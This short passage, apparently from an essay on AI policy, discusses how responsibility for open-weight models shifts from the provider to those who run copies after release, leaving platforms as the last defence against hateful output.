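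Open-weight models complicate this division of responsibility because the provider loses control at release. Before release, the provider can still train the model well, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-20b, and can fairly be held responsible for doing so. After release, only the person running a copy can add or remove safeguards. If that person is anonymous and wants to spread hate, the remaining defences are those of the platforms where the text appears.
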